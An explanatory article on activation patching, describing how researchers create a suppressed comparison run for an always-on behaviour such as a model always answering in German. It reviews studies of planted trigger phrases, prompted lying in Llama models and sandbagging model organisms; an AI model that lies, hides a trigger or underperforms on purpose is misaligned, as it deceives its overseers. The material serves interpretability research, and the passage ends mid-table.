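# Locating an always-on behaviour in a language model by suppressing it to create a comparison run

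## What is an always-on behaviour, and why does locating it need a second run?

An always-on behaviour is something a language model does on practically every input, with no trigger that can be removed to stop it. For example, a chat model trained to answer every question in German will respond "Der größte Planet ist Jupiter" when someone asks in English which planet is the largest. Researchers want to find which layers and components produce the behaviour, and at which points in the text. Their standard tool is activation patching, which compares a run of the model that shows the behaviour with a run that does not. A model that always answers in German never produces the second run on its own, so researchers create one by suppressing the behaviour. They then have to work out what the comparison has located.

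Models like this exist. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) fine-tuned three open chat models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on twelve tasks, one of which was to always reply in German. (Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a narrow set of examples, which changes its weights, the numbers set by training.) When they fully fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 at the highest learning rates they tried, 97–100% of its answers were in German. The word "practically" in the definition allows for the occasional exception. Loos and Eberle compared the fine-tuned models with the originals, so their work is direct evidence about an always-on behaviour but not about suppressing one.

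### When a trigger supplies the second run

A behaviour is easier to locate when it depends on a trigger. The Gaperon models, an English-French family in three sizes, have a planted trigger of three Latin words. When English text ends in those words, the models continue it in French. A second planted sequence makes them continue in German. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) reports a 98.9% success rate for the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model. A researcher can get a comparison run without French by removing the Latin words.

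Replacing a trigger gives a slightly better comparison than deleting it. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) replaced the real trigger with one of ten fake Latin ones. Each fake had the same number of tokens per word as the real trigger (tokens are the words or pieces of words that a model reads). The two runs therefore have the same length and context, and differ little except in whether the trigger works.

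*How to train your model organism* (2026) measures the distinction with two rates. A model organism here is a model that researchers deliberately give some behaviour in order to study it. The first rate, *r*, is how often the behaviour occurs on prompts that contain the trigger, and the second, *r*<sub>c</sub>, is how often it occurs on counterfactual prompts that lack it. A high *r* alone proves little about the trigger, because the model may have learned to produce the output unconditionally. With a working trigger, *r* is high and *r*<sub>c</sub> is low. The always-German model has no trigger to remove. It answers in German whichever word is deleted from the question, so *r*<sub>c</sub> is about as high as *r*.

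Some cases are borderline. If a model answers in German except when asked for computer code, a request for code could serve as the second run, but it differs from a question about planets in so many other ways that the comparison would be poor.

### The parts of the model

A language model scores every token that could come next in a text, picks one, appends it and starts again. It computes the scores through a stack of layers, 32 of them in the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon. At each token position the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream (4,096 numbers in Gaperon). Every layer reads this vector and adds to it twice, once through its attention heads, which fetch information from other positions, and once through a feed-forward block, usually called an MLP, which works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into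 the next-token scores, known as logits, and then converts the logits into probabilities. An activation is any of these intermediate values on a particular input, so activations change from one question to the next while the model's weights stay the same.

Attention uses two vectors for each earlier token, a key and a value, which models store in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them for every new token. Loos and Eberle point out that in a transformer, the architecture behind most chat models, earlier tokens influence later ones only through this cache. In the German example, the answers alone don't show whether the altered processing of the question leaves something in the cache that makes the answer German, or whether the altered weights have their effect only while the model is producing the answer.

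### Activation patching, step by step

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the usual procedure. Applied to a model with a German trigger, it goes like this:

1. Choose two similar inputs, one that produces the behaviour and one that does not: the planet question with the real trigger, and the same question with a fake one.
2. Run the model on the first input and save an activation, say the output of one attention head in layer 12.
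3. Run the model on the second input, but overwrite that head's output with the saved value.
4. Measure how far the output has moved towards German.
5. Repeat for every other head, layer or position of interest.

Copying activations from a second run is precise because the researcher can vary one thing between the two prompts and hold the rest fixed. Setting a head's output to zero is less precise, since an activation carries many kinds of information and zeroing it destroys all of them. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Copying in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows which parts of the model process the landmark, while copying them from an Italian version of the first prompt shows which parts process the language.

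Step 4 needs a number. For the planet question a German answer would begin with "Der" and an English one with "The", so a convenient score is

S = log P("Der") − log P("The")

where P is the probability the model gives to that word as the first of its answer. The score is positive when the model leans towards German and negative when it leans towards English. It also equals the difference between the two words' logits, because the step from logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same amount from both. That makes it a natural unit, since the residual stream is a sum and each component's addition to it shifts the score by a roughly fixed amount. Probabilities behave worse. By Heimersheim and Nanda's reckoning, a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

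The score has two weaknesses. It rises when "Der" becomes more likely, but also when a patch merely damages the model and makes "The" less likely, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two words separately. It also depends on a single pair of words, which Kulumba and colleagues avoid by averaging the logits over a set of French words and a set of English ones.

A raw change in S means little until one knows how large a change was possible. Call the model's ordinary processing of the question the default run: nobody has done anything to stop the German. Suppose that a researcher also has a suppressed run, the same model on the same question with something added so that it answers in English. Copy an activation from the default run into the suppressed run and the recovered fraction is

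R = (patched − suppressed) / (default − suppressed)

where each word stands for the score S in that run. With invented numbers: the default run scores +6, the suppressed run −4 and the patched run +1. Then R = (1 + 4) / (6 + 4) = 0.5, and the patch has closed half the gap. An R of 0 means that it did nothing, and an R of 1 that it brought the German preference back in full.

Zhang and Nanda (2023) apply the same normalisation in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* to their clean and corrupted runs, the usual names for the run with the behaviour and the run without it. R can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. When Kulumba and colleagues patched single feed-forward blocks in the middle layers of Gaperon, they got values between −5% and −20%. A patched block sits among activations from the other run, and that mismatch alone can lower the score, so they do not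 conclude that these blocks work against French.

### Restoring and removing

Activations can be copied in either direction between the two runs. A restoring patch copies a component's activation from the default run into the suppressed run, which tests whether that component is enough to bring the German back. A removing patch copies the activation from the suppressed run into the default run, which tests whether the German survives without the component's usual activation. Researchers call these denoising and noising, respectively. Heimersheim and Nanda warn against treating them as one experiment done forwards and backwards.

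Restoring patches and removing patches can each miss heads that the other finds. Suppose the model answers in German only if two attention heads, A and B, are both active. Restoring A alone has no effect because B is still in its suppressed state, and the same is true of restoring B alone, so a researcher who ran only restoring patches would rule out both heads. Removing either head stops the German, so removing patches find both. Now suppose either head is enough by itself. Restoring either one brings the German back, but removing patches miss both heads because the remaining head still produces the German.

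Real models contain both kinds of arrangement. Researchers have found backup heads, which do little until another head fails and then take over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup replaced about 70% of what the first head had contributed. A patch that removed the first head would show only the remaining 30%.

A restoring patch can also succeed without locating the origin of the behaviour, because an activation from a late layer already contains the results of everything before it. For example, copying the entire residual stream at the final position, just after the last layer, makes R exactly 1 for the first word of the answer, because the model computes that word from this vector alone. This doesn't show where the German comes from. Heimersheim and Nanda describe what a successful restoring patch finds as a cross-section of the circuit, a place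 through which the whole signal passes, which may be well downstream of the origin. A successful removing patch supports the claim that the component is part of the circuit on those inputs, but doesn't establish whether it could produce the behaviour alone.

### Why two ordinary questions will not do

Suppose a researcher skips the suppressed run and patches between two everyday questions, one about the largest planet and one about the longest river. The always-German model starts both answers with "Der". If the planet run scores 6.0 and the river run 5.9 (again, invented numbers), the gap in the denominator is only 0.1. A patch from the planet run into the river run that raises the score by 0.2, for whatever reason, then gets a meaningless recovered fraction of 2, and one that lowers it by 0.3 gets an equally meaningless −3.

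Milder forms of this problem are already known. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) warns that when the denominator is near zero, tiny changes in score produce enormous percentages. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) drops pairs with small denominators before computing the fraction, and on one task kept 229 of 256. A similar filter would discard nearly everything if it were applied to ordinary questions put to the always-German model.

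A better formula would not fix the experiment either, because patching only traces what differs between the two runs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them finds the parts that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not the part that makes the answer a country, since that part does the same thing in both runs. The same follows for German without an experiment. Whatever produces German is active in both the planet run and the river run, so copying it across changes almost nothing, and the patch finds only what distinguishes planets from rivers.

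Some techniques need only a single prompt, but each has a problem here. Zeroing a component is always possible, but it has the drawback already mentioned. Another option is to replace the component's output with its average over many inputs, but if the model answers all of those in German, the average still contains the German. A third method adds random noise to the tokens that matter for the behaviour, and here no token matters more than the rest. Even where noise can be used, the choice of second run affects the result. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with swapping in a similar word, on factual recall in the older model GPT-2 XL, and noise produced a peak in the middle layers two to five times as high as word swaps did. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states it never normally enters, and they recommend the swap.

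Many of the field's tools are designed for cases where a comparison run is already available. The benchmark used in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition in locating model components, supplies a counterfactual input for every example. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, studies reward models, which score the quality of answers and learn from pairs of a better and a worse answer. Each pair is a ready-made contrast, which Nadaf notes that ordinary language models do "not have for free".

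### Making the missing run

According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the second input should remove the information relevant to the behaviour and leave everything else as similar as possible. Nothing in the planet question makes the answer German, so there is nothing to remove. The researcher can instead add an instruction to the user's message, such as "Answer in English", or add a system prompt, which is text that an operator places ahead of the conversation. The researcher can also leave the text alone and steer the model, which means changing its output by adding a direction, called a steering vector, to its activations or taking one out.

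Related work has also used prompts to create contrasts. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) studies models that underperform on purpose. In one set-up, the researchers do no training and simply tell the model to answer badly. That prompt creates the behaviour under study, whereas the prompt for the always-German model has to suppress a behaviour learned in training.

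The suppressor is whichever of these the researcher adds, together with the processing it sets off. Because the two runs now differ by the suppressor, patching may locate it instead of whatever makes the model answer in German.

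## How is the second run made with an instruction or a system prompt?

The simplest suppressor for the always-German model is a plain request, "Answer in English", in the user's message or in a system prompt. A usable comparison takes a few more steps:

1. Write the suppressing instruction.
2. Write a neutral instruction of the same length for the default run.
3. Check that the first instruction stops the behaviour and the second does not.
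4. Discard the questions on which either one fails.
5. Line up the token positions of the two runs.
6. Choose a score.
7. Patch layer by layer.
8. Patch the individual heads in the layers that had an effect.

None of the studies below applied this procedure to a behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained to be always on. In the closest match, an early study called *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) used a system prompt to make Llama-2-70b-chat lie. This 70-billion-parameter model normally answers easy questions honestly, so honesty corresponds to the German here, and the lying prompt is the suppressor. The other studies mostly compare two prompts with different instructions, so their evidence comes from a similar setting.

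### Writing the two prompts

Without step 2, only the suppressed run would contain an instruction, so the runs would differ in length and in the presence of an instruction, as well as in language. "Answer in writing" is a reasonable neutral partner for "Answer in English" because it has the same number of words and asks for something a chat model does anyway. The researcher still has to count tokens, because a model may split one word into several. "Answer in German" would be a poor partner because it would add a request for German to whatever tendency to use German training produced, and a patch could then restore the German by carrying over the request.

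The lying study has a version of this defect. Its honest runs used Llama 2's standard system prompt, which describes the model as an "honest assistant" and instructs it not to share false information. So the honest activations came from a model that was honest by default and was also prompted to be honest.

Other studies have kept the difference between the prompts very small. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (Pola and Balasubramanian, 2025) built prompts from some facts, an instruction and a note on the answer's format, and changed only the instruction, from "who wanted to go to the park?" to "who wanted to go to the river?" *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (Poonia and Jain, 2025) told a model in the system prompt what kind of student it was, and the prompts for different kinds of student differed by a single token.

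The position of the instruction also affects what patching can find. In a typical chat model, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. If "Answer in English" comes after the question about the largest planet, the activations on the question are identical in both runs, and copying them from one run to the other changes nothing. If the always-German model starts preparing a German answer while it processes the question, patching will miss it. A system prompt comes before the question, so it can change the activations at every later position, which lets patching search the question's positions too.

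It also explains the result of one of Pola and Balasubramanian's checks. They copied activations at positions within the facts, which come before the instruction, and no answer changed at any layer. They present this as a control for effects of position, but the activations there were the same in both runs, so copying them could not have changed any answer.

### Checking the suppression and discarding pairs

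A suppressing instruction can fail without anyone noticing if the researcher looks only at patching results. One of the eight lying prompts in the Llama study told the model to output "True" for false statements and "False" for true ones. It hardly worked. In one set-up with statements about companies, the model got 99.2% right under this prompt, slightly more than the 98.4% it got under the honest prompt. After patching it got 98.4%. With accuracy as the score, the recovered fraction is

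R = (98.4 − 99.2) / (98.4 − 99.2) = 1

If the prompt never suppressed the behaviour, patching can appear to recover it perfectly. The researcher therefore has to measure the behaviour in both runs before patching and read whole answers, since a model told to answer in English might return to German in its second sentence.

Behaviours are also harder to suppress in some models than in others. The prompts that got the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 to lie worked poorly on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions.

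When the instruction works on most questions, researchers usually drop the rest. Poonia and Jain gave their student personas multiple-choice questions and kept only those that the first persona answered correctly and the second incorrectly, so that patching had a correct answer to restore. This limits the results to the questions kept. Positive and negative personas differed by just 0.0027 in the average probability of the correct answer, so the remaining questions were probably ones on which the model was already close to undecided. With the always-German model, "Answer in English" might work on short factual questions but fail on requests for poems, and the patching results would then provide no information about poems.

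### Lining up the positions

If a system prompt makes the suppressed run five tokens longer, "planet" might be token 12 in the default run and token 17 in the suppressed run. Copying activations from position 12 of the default run to position 12 of the suppressed run would then put the activation for "planet" on a different token. Even if the words are matched correctly, their positions still differ, and many models build a token's position into its key. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, the two prompts align token by token, so the position information is the same in both runs.

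Models that write out their reasoning before answering make this harder, because the reasoning varies in length. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) chose a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model partly because it answers without writing out its reasoning, so every prompt keeps to a fixed template.

When the prompts cannot be made equal in length, the researcher can match positions by counting backwards from the end. The standard Llama 2 system prompt is much longer than most of the lying prompts, but both runs share the question and the opening of the answer. Campbell and colleagues patched only the last 25 positions, where the texts largely coincide. This leaves out the system prompt, whose tokens have no counterparts in the other run.

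### Choosing a score

The score *S* compares "Der" with "The", so it works only if the answer begins with one of those words. A model told to answer in English may start with "Sure" instead, and *S* then compares two words the model was unlikely to write.

Campbell and colleagues ran into this problem. When they told the model to lie about a false statement, it tended to begin with filler such as "That's simple!" before calling the statement true, but it went straight to "False" when told to lie about a true one. Comparing "True" and "False" at the first token therefore made the model seem to strongly prefer "False", even though it was lying in both cases. They fixed this by writing the start of the answer themselves, for example "Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely", so that the next token had to be the verdict.

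The opening is harder to choose for the always-German model, because most openings are in one language or the other. An English opening would push the model towards English and so act as a second suppressor. One solution is to begin both answers with "Jupiter", which is spelled the same in both languages, and compare "ist" with "is" as the next word. Names and numbers would also work as openings for many other factual questions.

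Pola and Balasubramanian used a cruder score, the flip rate: the share of questions on which a patch changes the model's top answer to that of the other prompt. It has no denominator that could approach zero, but a patch that moved *S* from −4 to −0.1 would count as having no effect. Poonia and Jain took the change in the correct answer's logit and subtracted the average change over all four options, so a component also counts if it works by lowering the wrong answers.

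### Sweeping layers, then heads

A layer sweep repeats the patch at each layer, and the result depends heavily on which positions the researcher patches. Pola and Balasubramanian copied the residual stream at the instruction's keyword, such as "park", in three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. This usually changed the answer in early layers but almost never did past a certain layer, which suggests that the model had by then passed the information to other positions. In the 8-billion-parameter model, patching the last token before the answer had almost no effect in early layers and a moderate effect in later ones.

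Poonia and Jain found a similar progression in a 1-billion-parameter Llama. Patching had the largest effects in the feed-forward blocks of layers 1 to 3 and the attention of layers 9 to 11. In the first feed-forward block, patching only the persona's token had nearly the same effect as patching every position. Both studies trace the effect of a changed word through the model. In the always-German model, the changed word is "English", and an early peak at that token would show where the model processes the instruction.

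The head sweep comes second because there are so many heads. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* tests 1,152, and a few will look important by chance. The study therefore splits its prompt pairs into three groups. It uses the first to rank the heads by patching each one alone, the second to decide how many to keep by patching the top 1, 2, 4 and so on together, and the third to test the chosen set once.

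In many recent models, several attention heads share the same keys and values, so changing these for one head changes them for the others. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) avoids this by replacing each head's output just before the layer combines the outputs.

### Making Llama lie

Campbell and colleagues started with statements that a smaller Llama 2 model could label true or false with more than 85% confidence, so that wrong answers were unlikely to come from a lack of knowledge. The statements covered six subjects. Accuracy was above 95% in the best cases with the honest prompt and below 5% with the best lying prompts. A model answering at random would score about 50%, so a score near zero means that the model could identify the right answer and gave the other one.

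They first looked at how the model represents truth. For every attention head, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the head's output at the last position whether the statement is true. They trained the probes on honest runs and tested them on lying runs, and vice versa. In the early and middle layers, many probes transferred well, with up to 90% accuracy. After about layer 23, the accuracy of some probes fell to 10%. Guessing would give about 50%, so 10% means that the representation had reversed. Their explanation is that the lying model first works out whether the statement is true, as the honest model does, and then negates the result around layers 19 to 23.

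Patching pointed to the same layers. The researchers copied attention-head outputs from honest runs into lying runs, five layers at a time, to restore honesty. Patching layers 19 to 23 raised accuracy from 2% to 63%.

To narrow this down, they restored all but one of the 320 heads in those five layers, repeating this for each head, using 50 statements about science. Like a removing patch, this method finds pairs of heads that are both needed but misses heads that have a working backup. Accuracy fell when they left out any one of 46 heads. With only 50 statements, a single changed answer moves accuracy by two points, so some of the 46 may have been identified by chance.

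Restoring just these 46 heads, 0.9% of all the heads in the model, gave 83% on the full set of science statements, better than restoring all 320. Campbell and colleagues suspect that some of the other heads work against the honest answer, or that copying so many activations adds noise. The science set also supplied the 50 statements used to choose the heads, so the other five subjects are a better test:

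| Subject | Honest prompt | Lying prompt | Lying prompt, 46 heads restored | Recovered fraction | Honest prompt, heads copied from lying run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science facts | 96.2% | 4.4% | 83.0% | 0.86 | 19.5% |
| Cities | 83.9% | 4.5% | 68.8% | 0.81 | 48.2% |
| Companies | 98.4% | 3.1% | 72.1% | 0.72 | 9.3% |
| Animals | 89.9% | 5.1% | 63.5% | 0.69 | 13.1% |
| Inventions | 81.1% | 19.7% | 40.2% | 0.33 | 35.4% |
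| Chemical elements | 64.8% | 15.1% | 46.0% | 0.62 | 40.0% |

The recovered fractions come from putting the accuracies into the formula for *R*. The patch clearly failed only on inventions, where accuracy was 40.2%. On elements it closed more than half the gap, since accuracy reached 46.0% and the honest model itself scored only 64.8%. The last column shows the reverse experiment, a removing patch, in which the same heads take their activations from the lying run. It made the honest model mostly wrong on every subject, and nearly as wrong as the lying model on companies and animals.

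The wording of the suppressor also mattered. Campbell and colleagues chose the 46 heads using one lying prompt, then tried other prompts on the same science statements. With a prompt to answer "in a lying manner", restoring the heads raised accuracy from 2.5% to 88.1%. With a prompt to answer "in an inaccurate manner", restoring them raised it from 2.5% to only 44.0%. The honest runs were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the suppressed runs.

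A third prompt asked for answers "in a deceptive manner". Copying the heads' activations from the honest run into the lying run raised accuracy to 88.7%, but copying them from the lying run into the honest run left accuracy at 71.1%. For this prompt, the heads' honest activations were sufficient to restore most of the honesty but not necessary to keep most of it.

The result depended heavily on the number of positions patched. Restoring the 46 heads at the last 25 positions gave 83.0%, compared with 70.4% at the last 15, 35.2% at the last five and 8.8% at the final position alone. Patching only the final token, a common shortcut, would have shown almost no effect. The probes read only the final position, while most of the patching effect came from earlier ones, which complicates the agreement between the two methods. Campbell and colleagues leave open whether the reversal concerns truth,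 the intention to lie or merely the words "True" and "False".

### The October 2026 study

Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, studied instructed lying again in newer and smaller models, mainly the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They wrote 156 lying prompts and excluded the trials in which the model told the truth anyway. In each layer, they subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones to get a direction that represents truth. The directions from honest and lying runs were nearly parallel in the early layers. They began to diverge at about layer 9 of 32 and were almost opposite by the late layers. This agrees with the earlier probe result and uses far more prompts.

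For the patching, they used 20 of the prompts, with up to 100 examples each, and ran removing patches, which copy activations from the lying run into the honest one. They copied the average activation over many lying runs rather than the activation from a single matching run. This average contains whatever the lying runs have in common, including traces of the instruction to lie. If true and false statements are equally common, it doesn't contain the answer to any particular statement.

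Most heads had little or no effect. The strongest were in layers 13 to 15, and patching a handful of them together produced most of the effect on the answers, while patching the same number of randomly chosen heads produced almost none. Patching the strongest heads also turned the truth direction, and patching more of them turned it further. Yang and colleagues say the turning and the lying probably have a common cause, but don't claim that the turning causes the lying.

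In the failed trials, the model was instructed to lie but told the truth. Its activations still resembled those of a successful lie along one direction, but those of an honest answer along another. So part of the difference between an honest run and a lying run comes from the presence of the instruction, whether or not the model obeys it. Researchers who suppress an always-on behaviour would benefit from keeping the pairs in which suppression failed, so that they can make the same comparison.

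The paper extends its claim about turning directions to sycophancy (agreeing with a user's wrong opinion), but its statistics give little support for this. A test that shuffled the true and false labels gave p < 0.0001 for lying and p = 0.632 for sycophancy. Hallucination, which was supposed to show no turning, gave p = 0.0003.

### When the two runs write different texts

A one-word score covers only the start of an answer. After the first word, one run has written "Der" and the other "The", and each continues from its own text. The fifth word of the German answer does not correspond to the fifth word of the English one. Later activations differ because of the words already written, in addition to any difference due to the suppressor.

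Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, score whole answers instead. Applied to the always-German model, their method would work like this. The researcher first lets each run write its answer, which gives a German text G and an English text E. The researcher then returns to the suppressed run, copies in one head's activation from the default run, and feeds the model both finished texts in turn to see how probable it finds each of them. The head's score is

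log P(G) − log P(E)

where both probabilities come from the patched model. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. A long text is less probable than a short one, whichever head the researcher patches, but this shifts the scores of all heads by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

The method may have a weakness when the behaviour is answering in a particular language. Once an answer begins "Der größte Planet", even a suppressed model may continue in German. Most of the difference between heads could then come from the first word or two, so scoring the whole answer would add little to scoring the first word. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues did not test languages, so this weakness is hypothetical.

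They tested refusals, sycophancy and writing in verse on three chat models of about 10 to 14 billion parameters, with 50 prompt pairs per task. The verse task, in which the requested style runs through the whole answer, is the closest to the German case. Its system prompts were "Respond in verse" and "Respond in prose". To check their rankings, they steered the top-ranked heads and had another model judge whether the new answers showed the intended change while staying fluent and relevant. Averaged over all settings, steering succeeded 40% of the time with heads chosen by patching, 34% with heads chosen by probes and 27% with random heads. Attribution patching, a faster approximation that estimates the effect of every head from two forward passes and one backward pass, also reached 40%.

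The results behind these averages vary a lot. For verse in the Qwen model, one steering method worked 45% of the time with probe-selected heads and only 20% with patching-selected ones. On new prompts, success rates ranged from 10–30% for sycophancy to 40–80% for refusal. On the original sycophancy prompts, steering a random 3% of the heads could succeed every time, so successful steering is weak evidence that the model handles the behaviour in the chosen heads.

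### Copying the KV cache between two system prompts

The KV cache is another place to patch when answers are long, because it carries the effect of earlier tokens forward. In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 two system prompts. One made it a terse, deadpan emergency nurse, and the other an anxious, apologetic graduate of a coding course. Under each prompt, they asked the model why a sourdough starter had died. While the model answered under the nurse prompt, they overwrote its cache at every step with the cache from a separate run under the graduate prompt.

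They counted typical words of the graduate, such as "um" and "oh no", and measured repetition by dividing the number of different words by the total. Copying layers 1 to 8 had no effect. Copying layers 9 to 20 transferred the graduate's manner with little repetition, and copying layers 21 to 31 transferred some of it but made the text very repetitive. Copying all the layers produced the most graduate words, but also phrases such as "three months, three months, three months". Narrower bands within layers 9 to 20 had a weaker effect than the whole band.

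Sun and colleagues point out an obvious flaw in this experiment. The copied cache contains everything the model had already written. In the German case, a cache from the default run would contain German words, so the model might continue in German simply because the earlier text was German.

Their control removes this difference. Both runs process the same sequence of tokens and differ only in the system prompt, and the cache still passes from one to the other at each step. They then measured whether the activations at layer 28 were closer to those typical of the graduate (positive numbers) or of the nurse (negative numbers):

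| Layers copied | Graduate words per 100, separate texts | Share of different words, separate texts | Shift at layer 28, separate texts | Shift at layer 28, same text | Graduate words per 100, same text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 0.0 | 0.85 | −1.38 | −1.09 | 0.0 |
| 9–20 | 15.5 | 0.77 | +3.83 | +3.60 | 10.7 |
| 21–31 | 10.3 | 0.39 | +4.09 | +2.42 | 9.2 |
| All | 21.8 | 0.65 | +3.96 | +2.83 | 3.3 |

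The shift in the activations remained, almost unchanged for layers 9 to 20, so the graduate's earlier words cannot be its only cause. The behaviour weakened more, with the graduate words falling from 21.8 to 3.3 per 100 when Sun and colleagues copied all layers. The imported text may have produced most of these words in the first experiment, although forcing a fixed text on the model also made its output more repetitive. Sun and colleagues base no claims on these counts, and words like "um" are a doubtful measure because a damaged model may produce them too.

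The evidence is also limited to one model, one question, and one pair of personas chosen for being far apart, with ten samples per condition, each at most 50 tokens long. The layer numbers may not hold for any other pair.

The design would still work for the always-German model. The researcher would run the model on the same text twice, once with "Answer in English" and once with the neutral instruction, then copy the cache from the neutral run into the English one. If the next-word prediction then shifts towards German, the text cannot be the cause, because it is the same in both runs. The text would have to be short or neutral between the languages, since after a few English sentences even the neutral run might continue in English.

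## How is the second run made by steering the behaviour off?

Steering makes the second run by changing the model's activations instead of the prompt, so the token positions of the two runs match without padding. Once the answers begin, the researcher has to feed both runs the same text to keep them matched, as Sun and colleagues did in their cache experiment.

None of the studies below uses steering to turn off a behaviour that researchers deliberately trained to be always on. The closest evidence comes from steering chat models away from habits they learned in ordinary training. The claims about what patching must show in a steered run are supported only by argument.

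### Computing and using a steering vector

A steering vector is the difference between two averages taken at the same layer:

v = (mean activation with the behaviour) − (mean activation without it)

Averaging the differences over many pairs of examples cancels what varies between pairs, such as the topic, and keeps what consistently differs within them. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built their pairs from two-option questions. Each question appeared twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that showed the behaviour and once by the letter of the other answer. They subtracted the activations at the second letter from those at the first, then averaged the differences over all the questions.

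A steering vector for German already exists for ordinary chat models. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, ran the same questions and answers in German and English through small models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, then took the difference between the mean activations for the two languages near the end of the answer. A second version, which kept the question in English and varied only the language of the answer, worked about equally well.

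There are two ways to suppress a behaviour with such a vector. The researcher can subtract a multiple of it from the activation h:

h′ = h − αv

where α sets the strength. Or the researcher can project it out:

h′ = h − (h · u)u

where u is v rescaled to length 1, and h · u measures how far h points in that direction. Suppose that h · u is 3 at one token and 0.5 at another, and that αv has length 2. Subtraction leaves 1 at the first token, which may still be enough for German, and −1.5 at the second, which may be lower than anything the model normally produces. Projection leaves 0 at both. But zero isn't necessarily neutral either. If English text usually measures 0.8, then 0 is also an unusual value.

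A gentler method is to limit h · u. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) keep a model in its usual persona by raising h · u to a threshold τ wherever it falls below τ, leaving other activations unchanged. Applying the limit at one layer was not enough, so they applied it at several layers at once, settling on 8 of 64 in one model and 16 of 80 in another. The reverse of their formula would lower h · u to τ wherever it rises above τ, and τ could be the typical value for English text.

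### An always-on behaviour supplies only half of the contrast

Computing v requires examples without the behaviour, but the always-German model produces none by default. The usual solution is to prompt for them, which reintroduces the suppressor from the previous section. The vector then contains every consistent difference between the two sets of prompts.

The Assistant Axis is a good example because chat models present themselves as a helpful AI assistant by default. Lu and colleagues wanted the direction that separates this persona from others. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, such as a bard, a ghost or a consultant, and had the model answer 240 questions in these roles. Another model discarded the answers that did not take on the role. For comparison, the model answered the same questions as itself, with no system prompt or a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself".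 The axis is the mean activation over the default answers minus the mean over the fully role-played ones.

The neutral prompts make the two sets of answers more comparable, since most of the default answers also followed a system prompt. But only the role-played answers followed an instruction to be someone else. The roles also have a character of their own on average, with "enigmatic", "subversive" and "dramatic" among the traits furthest from the Assistant end of the axis.

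Steering a model away from the Assistant persona can bring out another persona. Lu and colleagues gave three models of 27 to 70 billion parameters roles that the models normally play while still calling themselves an AI. With moderate steering, Qwen invented human lives. When it was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it said it was born in São Paulo, whereas the unsteered model named the laboratory that developed it. Gemma more often took on non-human characters, and Llama was split between human and non-human ones. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose. These steered runs therefore differ from the normal ones by more than the absence of the Assistant persona. If a researcher patched between the two Qwen runs, some of the components found would be ones that help write about São Paulo.

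Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) use a narrower contrast in *Behavioral Couplings*. For each behaviour, they write five positive prompts that ask for it and five negative prompts that ask for a contrasting behaviour or a refusal. They sample 500 responses for each set, discard those that don't fit their prompt, average the activations over the response tokens, and subtract the negative mean from the positive one. For a model that prefers owls, a negative prompt might ask it to prefer eagles. The vector would then point from eagles to owls, so subtracting it could make the model prefer eagles instead of removing its preference. This is less of a problem for the always-German model, because an answer has to be in some language and the researcher wants English. For a behaviour such as flattery, the choice between neutral and rude negative examples would matter a great deal.

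The researcher can avoid the suppressing prompt by supplying the text instead of asking the model to write it. The always-German model can read an English answer even though it would never write one. Akar's vector and the answer-letter vectors of Panickssery and colleagues both come from text that researchers supplied. However, the vector may then represent the language the model is reading rather than the tendency to answer in German, and the calculation of v does not distinguish between the two.

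### What patching must show when one layer is steered

Suppose that the researcher subtracts αv after layer L at every position, and that both runs process the same tokens. Four results follow from the way a transformer works, whichever model and behaviour are involved:

- Every activation before the subtraction is identical in the two runs, so patches there have no effect.
- Restoring the whole residual stream just after the subtraction, at all positions, makes the recovered fraction R exactly 1.
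- Among individual components, only those after layer L can have an effect.
- Part of the vector travels along the residual stream to the output without passing through any component, so restoring components cannot undo that part.

A four-layer toy model shows how misleading this can be. Its residual stream is a single number that measures German, and the stream's final value is the score S. The stream starts at 0. Layer 1 adds 1 for every question and is the only source of the German. Layers 2 and 3 each add an amount equal to their input, and layer 4 adds a quarter of its input. In the steered run, the researcher subtracts 4 after layer 2.

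| Layer | Default run: layer adds | Default run: stream | Steered run: layer adds | Steered run: stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 1 | +1 | 1 |
| 2 | +1 | 2 | +1 | 2, then −2 after the subtraction |
| 3 | +2 | 4 | −2 | −4 |
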